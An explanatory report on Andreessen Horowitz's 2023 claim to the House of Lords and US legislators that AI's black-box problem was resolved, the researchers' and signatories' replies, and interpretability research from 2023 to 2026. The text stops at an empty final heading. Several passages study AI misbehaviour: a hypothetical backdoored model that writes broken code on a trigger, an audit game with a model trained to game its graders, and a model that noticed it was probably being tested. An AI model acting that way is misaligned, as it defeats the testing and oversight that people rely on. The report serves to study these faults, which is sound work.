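# Andreessen Horowitz's claim to the House of Lords that AI's black-box problem was resolved, and the replies to it

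## The claim and the documents that carry it

In late 2023 the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) sent written evidence on large language models to a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, which published it as LLM0114. In one sentence, the firm claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the "black box" problem, the complaint that nobody can follow how an AI model reaches its conclusions. Researchers who study how AI models work internally replied that this was false. Two people who had put their names to the claim, the programmer John Carmack and the a16z partner Martin Casado, later conceded that it was wrong.

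That autumn the firm and its partners also made the claim to President Biden and, twice, to a forum of the US Senate, where they said "solved" instead of "resolved". This report calls both versions the resolved claim. The claim filled a specific gap in the firm's case against regulating AI.

### The firm and the inquiry

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the firm in 2009, and by January 2026 it managed about $90 billion, according to the *Andreessen Horowitz* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. In a letter to a California state senator, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said it held stakes in nearly 100 AI development firms and called itself a leading investor in open-source AI developers. It used much the same words in comments on US science policy, *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025). Rules that made open models harder to release would presumably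 cost some of those companies money. The firm's statements may still be true, but this financial interest is a reason to want evidence for them.

The Lords inquiry opened on 7 July 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*. OpenUK (2024), a British industry body for open technology, reprinted the committee's questions in its submission. The committee asked how language models would develop over the next three years, what the main risks and opportunities were, whether regulators had the expertise to respond, and how Britain's approach compared with those of the EU, the US and China. Under the question on regulation, it also gave a16z an opening by asking, "What are the implications of open-source models proliferating?"

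### Black boxes, weights and open models

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from what came before. Engineers write the code that trains and runs the model, but they do not write its weights, the numbers that determine what it will say. The training process adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the predictions, and even a small model has billions of them.

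A model is called a black box because someone with access can see what goes in, what comes out and every weight, and still not know how the model turns inputs into outputs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that for decades the conventional wisdom was that models were inscrutable in this way and that opening them up was impossible. Researchers in the field of interpretability are trying to open them up.

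Nobody can say exactly what each number inside a language model means. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of halting advanced AI development, and his co-author write that the engineers of the chess program Deep Blue could have done this for their program, because they had put each number there for a purpose. The comparison appears in If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page that accompanies their book.

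In ordinary software, "open source" means that anyone may read, change and reuse the human-written code under a licence that meets an agreed definition. For AI models, openness also depends on the weights, data, documentation and computing power (Ho and Liang, 2024). What a16z's documents call open source is mostly what others call an open-weight model. AI News' *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open-weight AI* defines that as a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own hardware. A closed model's weights stay with the company that made it. OpenUK warned the Lords about this confusion. It said Meta's Llama 2 was not open source because its licence included commercial restrictions, while the Falcon model from the United Arab Emirates was.

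### Four documents in one autumn

The earliest document is Marc Andreessen's written statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, dated 24 October 2023. The forum was a series of meetings at which a bipartisan group of senators heard from invited experts. *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists Andreessen among the guests at the session on innovation. Andreessen already makes the claim in his statement, using the word "solved". The claim therefore predates the executive order that a16z's best-known letter was written to oppose.

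President Biden signed that order on 30 October. Among other things, it required companies developing powerful "dual-use" models to report to the government on their training and share safety test results. A group of academics, investors and startup heads then published an open letter to Biden objecting that the order could stifle open-source AI. *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (Le, 2024) dates the letter to 3 November. Casado posted it on his own account. The letter made the claim using the word "resolved".

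People noticed the letter largely because of who signed it. Besides Andreessen and Horowitz, the signatories included Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, along with Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. The Press Herald, which reported that a16z had sent the letter, also named Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit, Tobi Lütke of Shopify and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. Several of these people knew a great deal about machine learning, so a White House aide could reasonably have taken their names as a sign that somebody competent had checked the technical content.

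The Lords evidence probably came next. Its date is uncertain, and the best clue is its number, because the next submission, OpenUK's LLM0115, is dated 13 November 2023. If the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee numbered submissions roughly as they arrived, a16z's came in around the middle of that month. That would be after the call for evidence, which ran from July to September according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. OpenUK's submission was just as late, and both may have been prompted by the committee's 8 November hearing on open and closed models, which had witnesses from Mozilla.ai and Hugging Face.

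The last of the four documents is *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), written for the Senate forum's 6 December session, "AI, Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". It repeats word for word the sentence from Andreessen's October statement.

Much of the Lords evidence is American material with the country changed. Casado told the senators that the ability of the US economy to benefit from AI depended critically on whether companies within the US developed it, and the Lords evidence has the same sentence about the UK. But in the copy that circulates online as *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models* (the misspelling is in the title), the section on national security still begins with the statement that "America's AI leadership is crucial".

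That slip shows that the drafters worked from an American text. The text could in principle have been Casado's of 6 December, which makes the dating slightly less certain. But the wording of the black-box sentence matches the November letter to Biden and not Casado's version, so mid-November remains the best estimate.

### Two wordings, no source

The Senate version reads "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". In the Biden letter and the Lords evidence, "advances" becomes "advancements", "industry" becomes "sector", and "problem" becomes "issue". "Proponents" of AI safety guidelines who "point to" the black box become "advocates" who "allude to" it, and reasoning that is not "explainable" becomes logic that is "not transparent". Somebody appears to have reworded a single sentence phrase by phrase. *If Anyone Builds It* prints the second version in full, and a commenter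 quotes it identically under *EIS XIII* (2024), a post by the interpretability researcher Casper, so its text is not in doubt.

"Resolved" and "solved" make the same assertion, and neither version has a qualifier such as "partly" or "for some models". "Resolved" is also unlikely to have been a retreat from "solved", because Casado used "solved" again in December, after the letter had gone out.

Neither document names a study, method or laboratory that had solved the problem, or a model on which it had been solved, so a senator or peer who wanted to check the claim had nothing to look up. Casper later guessed that publicity around Anthropic's interpretability work had led to the claim, which the timing makes plausible. The omission is especially awkward in Casado's statement, because he opens it by complaining that people who warn of AI catastrophe offer "minimal or no data to substantiate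 their claims", and asks that decisions about AI rest on "factual, data-driven analysis".

### What the claim was for

The sentence comes at the end of an argument about safety in Casado's statement, and the argument depends on it.

Casado argued that when developers publish their code, "Thousands, if not millions, of eyes pore over each line", and the community finds and repairs weaknesses that might go unnoticed for years in a closed product. Open code is therefore safer than closed code, on his account, and this scrutiny "makes overbearing regulations unnecessary". The obvious objection is that an AI model is a black box, so it is unclear what outsiders could learn by inspecting one. The claim that the black-box problem has been resolved is meant to answer this objection. If the problem is resolved, the argument goes, inspection works on models as it works on code, the "integrity" of open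 models is assured, and heavy regulation has no safety problem left to address.

The first half of the argument is reasonable for ordinary software, though public code can also carry serious bugs for a long time. The argument goes wrong when it moves to models. The code that runs a language model is fairly short, and a competent programmer can read it. But that code is nearly the same whether the model gives good or dangerous medical advice, because the difference is in the weights. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, has about eight billion weights. A person who read one per second, without sleeping, would finish in roughly 250 years and would have learned almost nothing about why the model answers as it does. The weights contain no equivalent of a faulty line of code. The phrase "open source code models", which appears in the Senate version, conflates the code with the weights.

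The many-eyes argument therefore applies to models only if someone has found a way to turn weights into something a reviewer can understand. The firm concedes this in its own text, since it would otherwise have had no need to raise the black-box problem and say it was resolved. Without that claim, the objection to the many-eyes argument still holds.

Even if the claim had been true, the conclusion would not follow. Explaining why a model does something harmful does not fix it, and a fully transparent model can still be badly made. Someone would have to examine billions of weights, which is a large job even with good tools, and then retrain the model. People who had already downloaded the old weights could go on using them. Solving the black-box problem would also not favour open models as such, because the makers of closed models could apply the same methods to their own weights. Open models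 would keep one advantage, that outsiders could check the results themselves.

That advantage already exists in a weaker form, and this part of the safety argument is worth keeping. The Open Source Initiative's *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), sent to a US agency that was studying open models, cites work by Stephen Casper and colleagues on auditing. They found that auditors with access to a model's weights and internal activity can mount stronger attacks on it and "more thoroughly interpret" it than auditors who can only send it questions. This is a difference of degree, so it supports publishing weights without implying that anyone can yet read them.

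### The arguments that do not need it

Most of a16z's case does not concern the black box. On competition, it argues that reporting duties and licences are cheap for Google or Microsoft but expensive for a startup, so large companies have reason to welcome rules that keep rivals out. One can dispute how heavy any given rule would be, but SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) reports that the Lords committee also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture.

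The argument from academic research is stronger still. The firm told the Lords that training a large model costs far more than a university can usually pay, so academics could not meaningfully take part in the work without open models. This argument holds even if the black-box problem is unresolved, and it is in some tension with the claim that the problem was resolved. One of the main things academics do with open weights is try to find out how models work, and they would have little reason to do that if industry had already settled the question.

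In both the American and the British text, the firm warned that China was building AI into its military and surveillance apparatus, and that overbearing regulation would weaken the West's security and its influence over global norms. This argument does not depend on interpretability. It is harder to reconcile with the case for openness, because Chinese developers can download open weights like anyone else. The firm has since recast the point in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, which argues that whoever supplies the open models others build on gains influence over the whole system, and says that 80 percent of developers working with open tools use Chinese ones.

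### The firm's later filings

In August 2024 a16z wrote to Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. The letter opens with seven objections, including that the bill would burden startups, create criminal penalties and favour closed models over open ones. None of them depends on whether anyone can explain what a model does. The detailed sections on cost thresholds, perjury and civil liability also leave out the black-box problem, although the letter was a natural place to repeat or withdraw the claim that it had been resolved.

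By 2026 the industry was making a more careful case for openness. Nvidia's copy of an open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, lists Andreessen Horowitz among the signatories. In the text that Microsoft (2026) published, the signatories still draw the comparison with open-source software, but they describe the benefit as letting many researchers "examine [the models'] behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards, and improve them over time". People can test how a model behaves without being able to explain its computations, so this version of the argument does not depend on the claim that the black-box problem had been resolved.

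*Lies and deception*, an article Lovely co-wrote during the fight over SB 1047, reported that Casado still had the Biden letter pinned to the top of his Twitter page months after admitting the error, and that neither Casado nor the firm had answered a request for comment. *If Anyone Builds It* later reported no known attempt by the firm or any signatory to correct the record with either government.

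## What researchers and signatories said in reply

Nobody seems to have publicly defended the claim that the black-box problem was resolved once people began to question it. Critics called it false from early 2024, and by June Carmack and Casado had agreed with them. People disagreed instead about whose fault the error was and whether a16z had lied.

### The first objections

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, included the Lords evidence in *Links For February 2024* (2024), one of the regular lists of links on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that no AI researcher would support the claim, "despite some recent promising first steps". He concluded that Andreessen Horowitz either did not understand "even the very basics of the field it's investing in" or was "committing perjury". He referred readers to the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who had discussed the matter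 under the heading "The Quest For Sane Regulations".

Alexander overstated two things. Perjury is lying under oath, and the document a16z sent the Lords was unsworn. And LeCun, a very eminent AI researcher, had signed the Biden letter, which contained the same sentence. LeCun may not have believed the sentence or even noticed it, but that points to a possibility Alexander left out, that people sign statements without checking them.

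Neel Nanda runs the Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him, without giving a date, as saying that "almost any researcher in machine learning" should have known Andreessen Horowitz's statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he described his team's job as taking "these mysterious black boxes that can do magical things" and trying to understand them. Wiblin, who interviewed him, wrote in the episode summary that we don't know how AIs think, then softened this to "we don't know much".

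In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote only Nanda on a16z's statement itself, although they write as if several researchers had spoken up about it. Their other quotations are about the field in general. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work", and the book reports similar acknowledgements from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2024 and 2025.

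That is still good evidence of what specialists thought, and a later paper supports it. In January 2025, Nanda and many other researchers, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at rival companies would probably not have worked together on a list of the field's open problems if industry had resolved them more than a year earlier.

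### The argument over Anthropic's publicity

The claim came up again in May 2024, in an argument about a new Anthropic paper on sparse autoencoders. These are simple networks that researchers train to split a model's internal activity into features, patterns that appear to stand for recognisable concepts. Stephen Casper of MIT reviewed the paper in *EIS XIII* the day it came out and thought it fell short. He had published ten predictions about it beforehand, each with a probability. By his scoring, he had expected the equivalent of 3.74 successes, and he counted three.

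Casper was more worried about how Anthropic presented such work. He objected to sweeping statements like "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and pointed out that Anthropic did not take part in peer review, which normally catches such claims. He had begun to wonder whether the research was partly "safety washing", work that makes a company look careful without making its models safer. He also thought the publicity had done harm outside the field, writing that it "seems to have led to" a policy memo's claim that mechanistic interpretability was solved.

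A commenter who agreed with most of the post called this part unfair, because Anthropic's team had been clear that the problem was far from solved. The commenter quoted Chris Olah, whom Amodei describes as one of the first people to try to open the black box systematically. Olah had told the New York Times that there were "lots of other challenges ahead of us", though "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". The commenter also cited a passage in the paper about how hard it was to evaluate the results. The commenter thought Anthropic was overstating its progress, but wrote that "this error is on a16z, not Anthropic". A second commenter said a16z was telling "bald faced lies to major governments".

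Casper replied that the objections were "basically fair". He still thought that when people in government come to believe interpretability is solved, "we have to ask where this misconception came from", and he expected that confident statements in papers contributed. One reader thought it at least somewhat reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively, so that their words would be harder for "adversarial actors" to misuse. The reader admitted that this was an annoying request and might not be worth it. Another pointed out that eye-catching results help build excitement about the field.

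Both sides relied on evidence that came too late. The sentence about large models comes from the May 2024 paper, so it cannot have misled anyone drafting a letter in the autumn of 2023. Olah's remark and the paper's caveats are just as late, so they don't show what Anthropic was telling people in October 2023. The publicity that could have influenced the letter came out that month and was about an experiment on a very small model. Casper linked to it as part of a pattern. He wrote that Anthropic and its employees would announce groundbreaking progress and then add that "there remains progress to be made before interpretability is solved". If that description is fair, anyone who read to the end would have learned that the problem was still open.

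Casper's remaining point is weaker but reasonable. Busy people read headlines, and "progress" can become "solved" after a few retellings. Nobody has shown that this happened at a16z, whose documents cite no research for the claim. More careful writing at Anthropic would have made no difference to a drafter who had not read the paper, or who did not much care whether the claim was true. Most of the blame has to fall on the people who made the claim to legislators in two countries without giving any evidence.

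### Carmack and Casado concede

In early June 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely posted admissions from two people who had signed on to the claim. One was Carmack, who is known for programming video games and now runs a startup trying to build artificial general intelligence. He had signed the Biden letter and, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, said he "hadn't proofread" it. He called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue".

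Carmack presumably signed because he agreed with the letter's general aim and regarded the black-box sentence as a detail. Many people sign open letters on that basis. But his name helped make the letter's technical content look reliable.

Casado's concession matters more because he had done more to spread the claim. He posted the Biden letter himself, and a month later he repeated the claim to the Senate forum in a statement that carried only his name. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that he acknowledged "when pressed" that the claim wasn't true. He may well have had help drafting the Senate statement, but he could hardly say, as Carmack did, that the text was somebody else's.

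These two admissions are better evidence against the claim than another critic's objection would have been. A sceptical reader could suspect Nanda or Yudkowsky of wanting the claim to be false, because Nanda works for a company that sells access to closed models and Yudkowsky wants to halt the development of advanced AI. Casado's firm invests in open-source AI, so he had a strong reason to stand by the claim if he could.

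The senators and peers who had received the claim would not have seen either admission unless they followed the relevant people on Twitter. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had corrected the record with either government. They might not have known about a private letter to a committee clerk, but such a letter would do little for later readers, who would find the original evidence without a correction beside it.

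### Casado's later case for evidence

Casado told a conference in December 2024, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?", according to *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024). He thought he should be a voice in the debate over AI policy but "should not drive the conversation", as he said he had done over SB 1047, the California bill that the state's governor had vetoed that September. He hoped that academics and technologists would inform policymakers in future.

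Four days after that report, Casado set out his position in a Fortune commentary, *a16z partner Martin Casado* (2024). He argued that lawmakers should concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning new kinds of risk that a new technology brings and existing policy cannot handle. Internet worms were once such a risk. For AI, he wrote, the discussion of marginal risk was "still very much based on research questions and hypotheticals", so governments should keep to their existing rules until they understood it. He cited two common fears that had come to little: that OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release and that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election.

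Casado neither repeats nor withdraws the black-box claim in this piece, and most of his argument does not depend on it. A tester does not need to know how a model works to find out whether it helps someone do more damage than they could with a search engine.

The unsolved black-box problem weakens one step of Casado's argument. He wants to measure AI's risks against those of "existing computer systems", but engineers can read an ordinary program and cannot read a model. Even if opacity harms nobody by itself, as he could reply, it makes the understanding he asks for much harder to get, because tests only show how a model behaved in the cases somebody tried. If regulation has to wait for good evidence about such systems, it may be delayed for a long time, which benefits the people selling them in the meantime.

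Evidence-based policy does not require waiting. The computer scientist Dawn Song, who appeared with Casado at the conference, had co-written a proposal for science- and evidence-based AI policy. Brice says it too calls for a better understanding of AI's risks, but also for more transparency about how companies design and develop models and better monitoring of those models once they are in use. Those measures would produce some of the evidence that Casado says is missing.

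### Whether a16z lied

The claim that the black-box problem was resolved was a lie only if someone at a16z knew in the autumn of 2023 that it was unsolved. No published evidence shows what the drafters knew, so the case that a16z lied has to rest on indirect evidence.

Some of the evidence looks bad for the firm. The unqualified sentence removed an awkward objection to the firm's argument, and the firm stood to gain if governments accepted that argument. If Nanda is right, nobody competent could have reached the claim by misreading the research. The firm might have lied even though the claim was easy to expose, because the letter and the statements went to politicians, who were much less likely than Nanda to notice.

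Casado, however, conceded the point when pressed, which someone committed to a deception probably would not have done. His apparent failure to correct the record in 2024 is hard to excuse, but it doesn't show what he believed the year before.

Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for some of the people involved than for others. Nanda was talking about machine-learning researchers, and few of a venture capital firm's policy staff are researchers of that kind. Casado made his career in computer networking. Whoever wrote "open source code models" may have thought that a model is a kind of code that a patient reader could follow. But LeCun and Mensch, who both signed the Biden letter, build these systems. If they read the sentence, they must have known it was wrong, so the most charitable explanation for their signatures is the one Carmack gave for his.

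The documents mostly suggest carelessness. The claim appeared in four of them in about six weeks, and the evidence to the British Parliament still contained a reference to America's AI leadership. A firm that missed that slip could easily have missed a false sentence. Copying explains how the claim spread, but not where it came from. But somebody reworded the sentence for the November letter, which would have been difficult without reading it.

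The most likely explanation combines these. Someone wrote the sentence out of ignorance or a willingness to exaggerate, colleagues reused it because it was useful, and signatories who knew better did not read closely. The evidence doesn't show whether the original writer was ignorant or exaggerating. Early drafts of Andreessen's statement might show this, particularly if they included the writer's source or a colleague's objection. Casado's position is clearer from June 2024 onwards, because by then he knew the claim was false. If he never told the Senate, he can't blame a careless draft for that.

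## What interpretability experiments had shown, in 2023 and since

By the autumn of 2023, researchers had made two large attempts to label the parts of a language model. OpenAI's attempt, on a four-year-old model, mostly failed. Anthropic's went much better, but on a model with only one layer. Neither came close to supporting a16z's claim that the black-box problem was resolved. Later work has gone much further, but it still doesn't allow anyone to show that a large model is free of hidden faults.

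### What "resolved" would have to mean

Understanding a model can mean any of four things, some much harder than others. The easiest is naming what a part of the model represents, such as Arabic script. Another is tracing how the parts worked together to produce a particular answer. A third is using that knowledge to predict what the model will do in situations nobody has tried. The hardest is ruling out hidden faults by showing that nothing in the model would make it misbehave, even under rare conditions.

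The firm told legislators that solving the black-box problem assured the "integrity" of open models and so made heavy regulation unnecessary. That argument required the hardest kind of understanding, which is enough to rule out hidden faults. Suppose somebody trains a model to write subtly broken code whenever a prompt mentions a certain bank. A reviewer could name most of the model's parts, trace a thousand ordinary answers and correctly predict a thousand more, and would still miss the fault if no prompt mentioned the bank.

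No software fully meets this standard, and it would be unfair to demand perfection of AI models alone. A reasonable version would require only that reviewers catch most serious faults. But a reviewer of ordinary code can at least search for the line that mentions the bank.

### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

A neuron in a language model is a unit that takes in numbers and puts out one number, its activity. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to explain every neuron in GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. GPT-4 read passages of text marked with a neuron's activity at each word and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. It then estimated, from the explanation alone, how active the neuron would be on text. The closer the estimates came to the real activity, the higher the explanation scored.

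OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. It described most of those neurons as "not very interesting". The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and the method did worse on larger models. The researchers warned that even a high-scoring explanation could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only described a correlation. They said they had "a long way to go" before such techniques could reveal dishonesty.

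Even the good scores may have overstated how well the method worked. In September 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reported two stricter tests of the explanations. The first checked whether a neuron responded to all the text that fitted its explanation and to nothing else. In the second, researchers intervened on the neuron to see whether it carried the concept in the model's computation. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 had most confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal role of the kind described. OpenAI had therefore labelled only a small fraction of the neurons in one old model, and some of those labels were doubtful.

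### Anthropic's one-layer model

One reason for the poor results is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers suspected that models represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, an idea known as superposition. If this is right, researchers need to look for these combinations rather than single neurons, and a sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding them.

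The team ran a large amount of text through the model and recorded the activity of its 512 neurons, collecting 8 billion such records. They then trained the autoencoder to do two things with each record. Its first half turns the 512 numbers into 4,096 numbers, one for each candidate feature, and sets any negative ones to zero. Its second half tries to rebuild the original 512 from those. In symbols, if x is the list of neuron activities, the autoencoder looks for

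x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆

where each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons, each f is how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding x badly and also for using large amounts of f. The cheapest solution is to explain each record with only a few features. This is what "sparse" means, and without it the problem would have no useful answer, since there are endless ways to write 512 numbers as a sum of 4,096 patterns.

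A person, or another language model, has to name the features that the autoencoder finds. They do this by looking at the text on which a feature is active and working out what it has in common. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the text on which the feature was active. When the team switched the feature off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic. This shows that the model used the feature and that the autoencoder had not merely found a pattern in the data. The team admitted that they had picked this example partly because it was easy to analyse.

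To check how typical it was, one of the researchers scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median feature scored 12 out of 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the researcher could not even guess what it represented. The scoring covered only 162 features and neurons because the work was slow.

Bricken and colleagues were least sure how much of the layer their features explained. When they replaced the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79 percent of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provided. With an autoencoder of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5 percent. The team advised taking the numbers with "a significant grain of salt", partly because some of the features were not cleanly interpretable, so the 79 percent cannot be read as the share of the layer they understood.

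Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, later explained why such figures mislead. The last small gains in a model's predictions are the hardest to achieve, so even a small loss undoes a great deal of training. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), he estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually cut its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda broadly agreed, though he thought the loss was hard to convert accurately into computing power.

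Anthropic published the study on 4 October 2023, less than three weeks before the date of Andreessen's Senate statement. It was a real advance in naming, and by switching features on and off the team could also do a little tracing and prediction. The company's upbeat summary, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, said that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". This is about as close as that month's research publicity came to a16z's claim, and it still describes an obstacle. The same page says that not knowing why a network behaves as it does makes it "hard to certify that a model is truly safe".

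### From 512 neurons to 2.3 million

Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model that Meta had released that summer, gives an idea of the engineering involved. It has 2,293,760 neurons of the kind Anthropic studied, 4,480 times as many as Anthropic's model. This count multiplies 80 layers by 28,672 neurons per layer, using the dimensions listed in a configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a model built on Llama 2 70B. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts neurons in the same way.

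This ratio understates the difficulty. If Llama needed eight features per neuron, as in the main Anthropic run, researchers would have to interpret about 18 million features. The study also didn't examine attention heads, which move information between words, and Llama has 5,120 of them. Llama's depth also makes its features harder to interpret. In a one-layer model, a feature acts almost directly on the output, so researchers can see which words it makes more likely. In Llama, the effect of a feature in an early layer passes through dozens of later layers, any of which may change it.

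### Features and circuits in commercial models

Anthropic later scaled the method up. Its May 2024 paper, the one Casper and his commenters argued over, extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company was selling. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it enough, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This addressed a serious doubt about the 2023 study, that its results might not carry over to large models. The work still consisted mostly of naming features, and it was incomplete. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that more than 30 million features had been found, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

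In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing, a method that maps how features influence one another as a model produces an answer. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then used them to arrive at Austin. Researchers elsewhere also took up the method, as in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. But Lindsey and colleagues said that it gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it showed only part of what had happened in the model.

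Amodei nevertheless thought the field was close to an important advance, and he set Anthropic the goal of being able to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. That is roughly what ruling out hidden faults could reasonably mean, and for the head of a leading laboratory it was still a target some years after a16z had told governments that the problem was solved.

The most direct test of that ability so far is an Anthropic exercise with a deliberately flawed model. One group trained the model to do whatever it had learned that automatic graders liked, even when users would not like it. The model developed 52 odd behaviours as a result, such as putting chocolate in unsuitable recipes. Four other teams, who did not know about this training, had to find out what was wrong. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other methods. The fourth, which could only question the model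 from outside, failed.

Sceptics of interpretability should take this result seriously, and it supports a16z's more modest point that access to a model's internals helps outsiders check it. But the successful teams also had the training data, which developers of open-weight models often don't release. Finding one planted fault, in a model chosen because it had one, is also much easier than showing that another model has none.

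### Giving up on a complete explanation

Google DeepMind's interpretability team grew less hopeful about sparse autoencoders in the same period. In March 2025 it reported negative results on practical tasks, including detecting harmful intent in users' requests, some of them of kinds absent from the training data. A linear probe, a very simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity, did better than detectors built from a sparse autoencoder's features. At least on this task, having named features did not help with new cases.

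That December, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". It would choose problems that matter for safety and judge methods by whether they help. Nanda began a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. During safety tests, that model often remarked that it was probably in a test, which made it hard to tell whether it would behave as well outside one. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns that went with such remarks and tested it again, which required only a rough idea of what those patterns represented.

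This is a respectable case that full mechanistic explanation is the wrong goal. Anthropic's 2023 summary had pointed out that neuroscience produced treatments for epilepsy while much about the brain remained mysterious. Others disagree, and *Reverse engineering*, a page in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 people work full-time on the more ambitious approach. Either way, the argument does little to support a16z's claim. If a complete explanation is unnecessary, people can make models safer without solving the black-box problem, but they have to do so by testing and monitoring the models, and somebody has to make sure that this happens.

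Researchers from both 2023 experiments co-wrote Sharkey and colleagues' list of open problems, which appeared in a journal in September 2025. Joshua Batson had worked on Anthropic's one-layer study, and Jeff Wu and William Saunders had worked on OpenAI's study of GPT-2.

### Are neural networks "already clean"?

The best recent case that sceptics are too pessimistic is Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI study and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence. He says most neurons make sense individually after all, so sparse autoencoders may not be needed to untangle them.

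Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years researchers cited it as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary. He also presents an early audit of a language model, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model. The audit treats high and low activity in each neuron as separate cases. It finds that about 90 percent of these cases have one main function, 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

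If these figures hold up, they are a large improvement on one neuron in 300, and poor tools explain much of the pessimism of 2023. The reception was mixed. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Nanda thought it was interesting but did not change the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's inner workings.

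Hilton's number and Cammarata's can be reconciled because they measure different things. One can know the main function of nearly every neuron and still be unable to say how millions of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, and he calls his essay a "working hypothesis". Goodfire also has a commercial stake in the idea. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks about buying the company or working with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

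Goodfire followed the essay with more detailed findings. In one test, researchers removed the weakest 92 percent of neuron activity in a model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work but compared it with one of the field's original purposes, to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone encounters it. An explanation that fits a neuron's activity on one collection of text may not fit its activity on another kind of text. OpenAI's researchers had given the same warning about their own explanations in 2023. The few percent of neurons that remain unexplained would still number in the tens of thousands in a model of this size, and a fault could lie among them.

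Cammarata's essay also strengthens an older complaint that the term "black box" exaggerates how mysterious neural networks are. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that researchers "understand the math of the trained network exactly". They can record every neuron, silence or stimulate any of them, and run any input, none of which is possible with a living brain. In that sense the network is not a black box, though much of what is inside it remains unexplained.

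### Reading a model's activity in words

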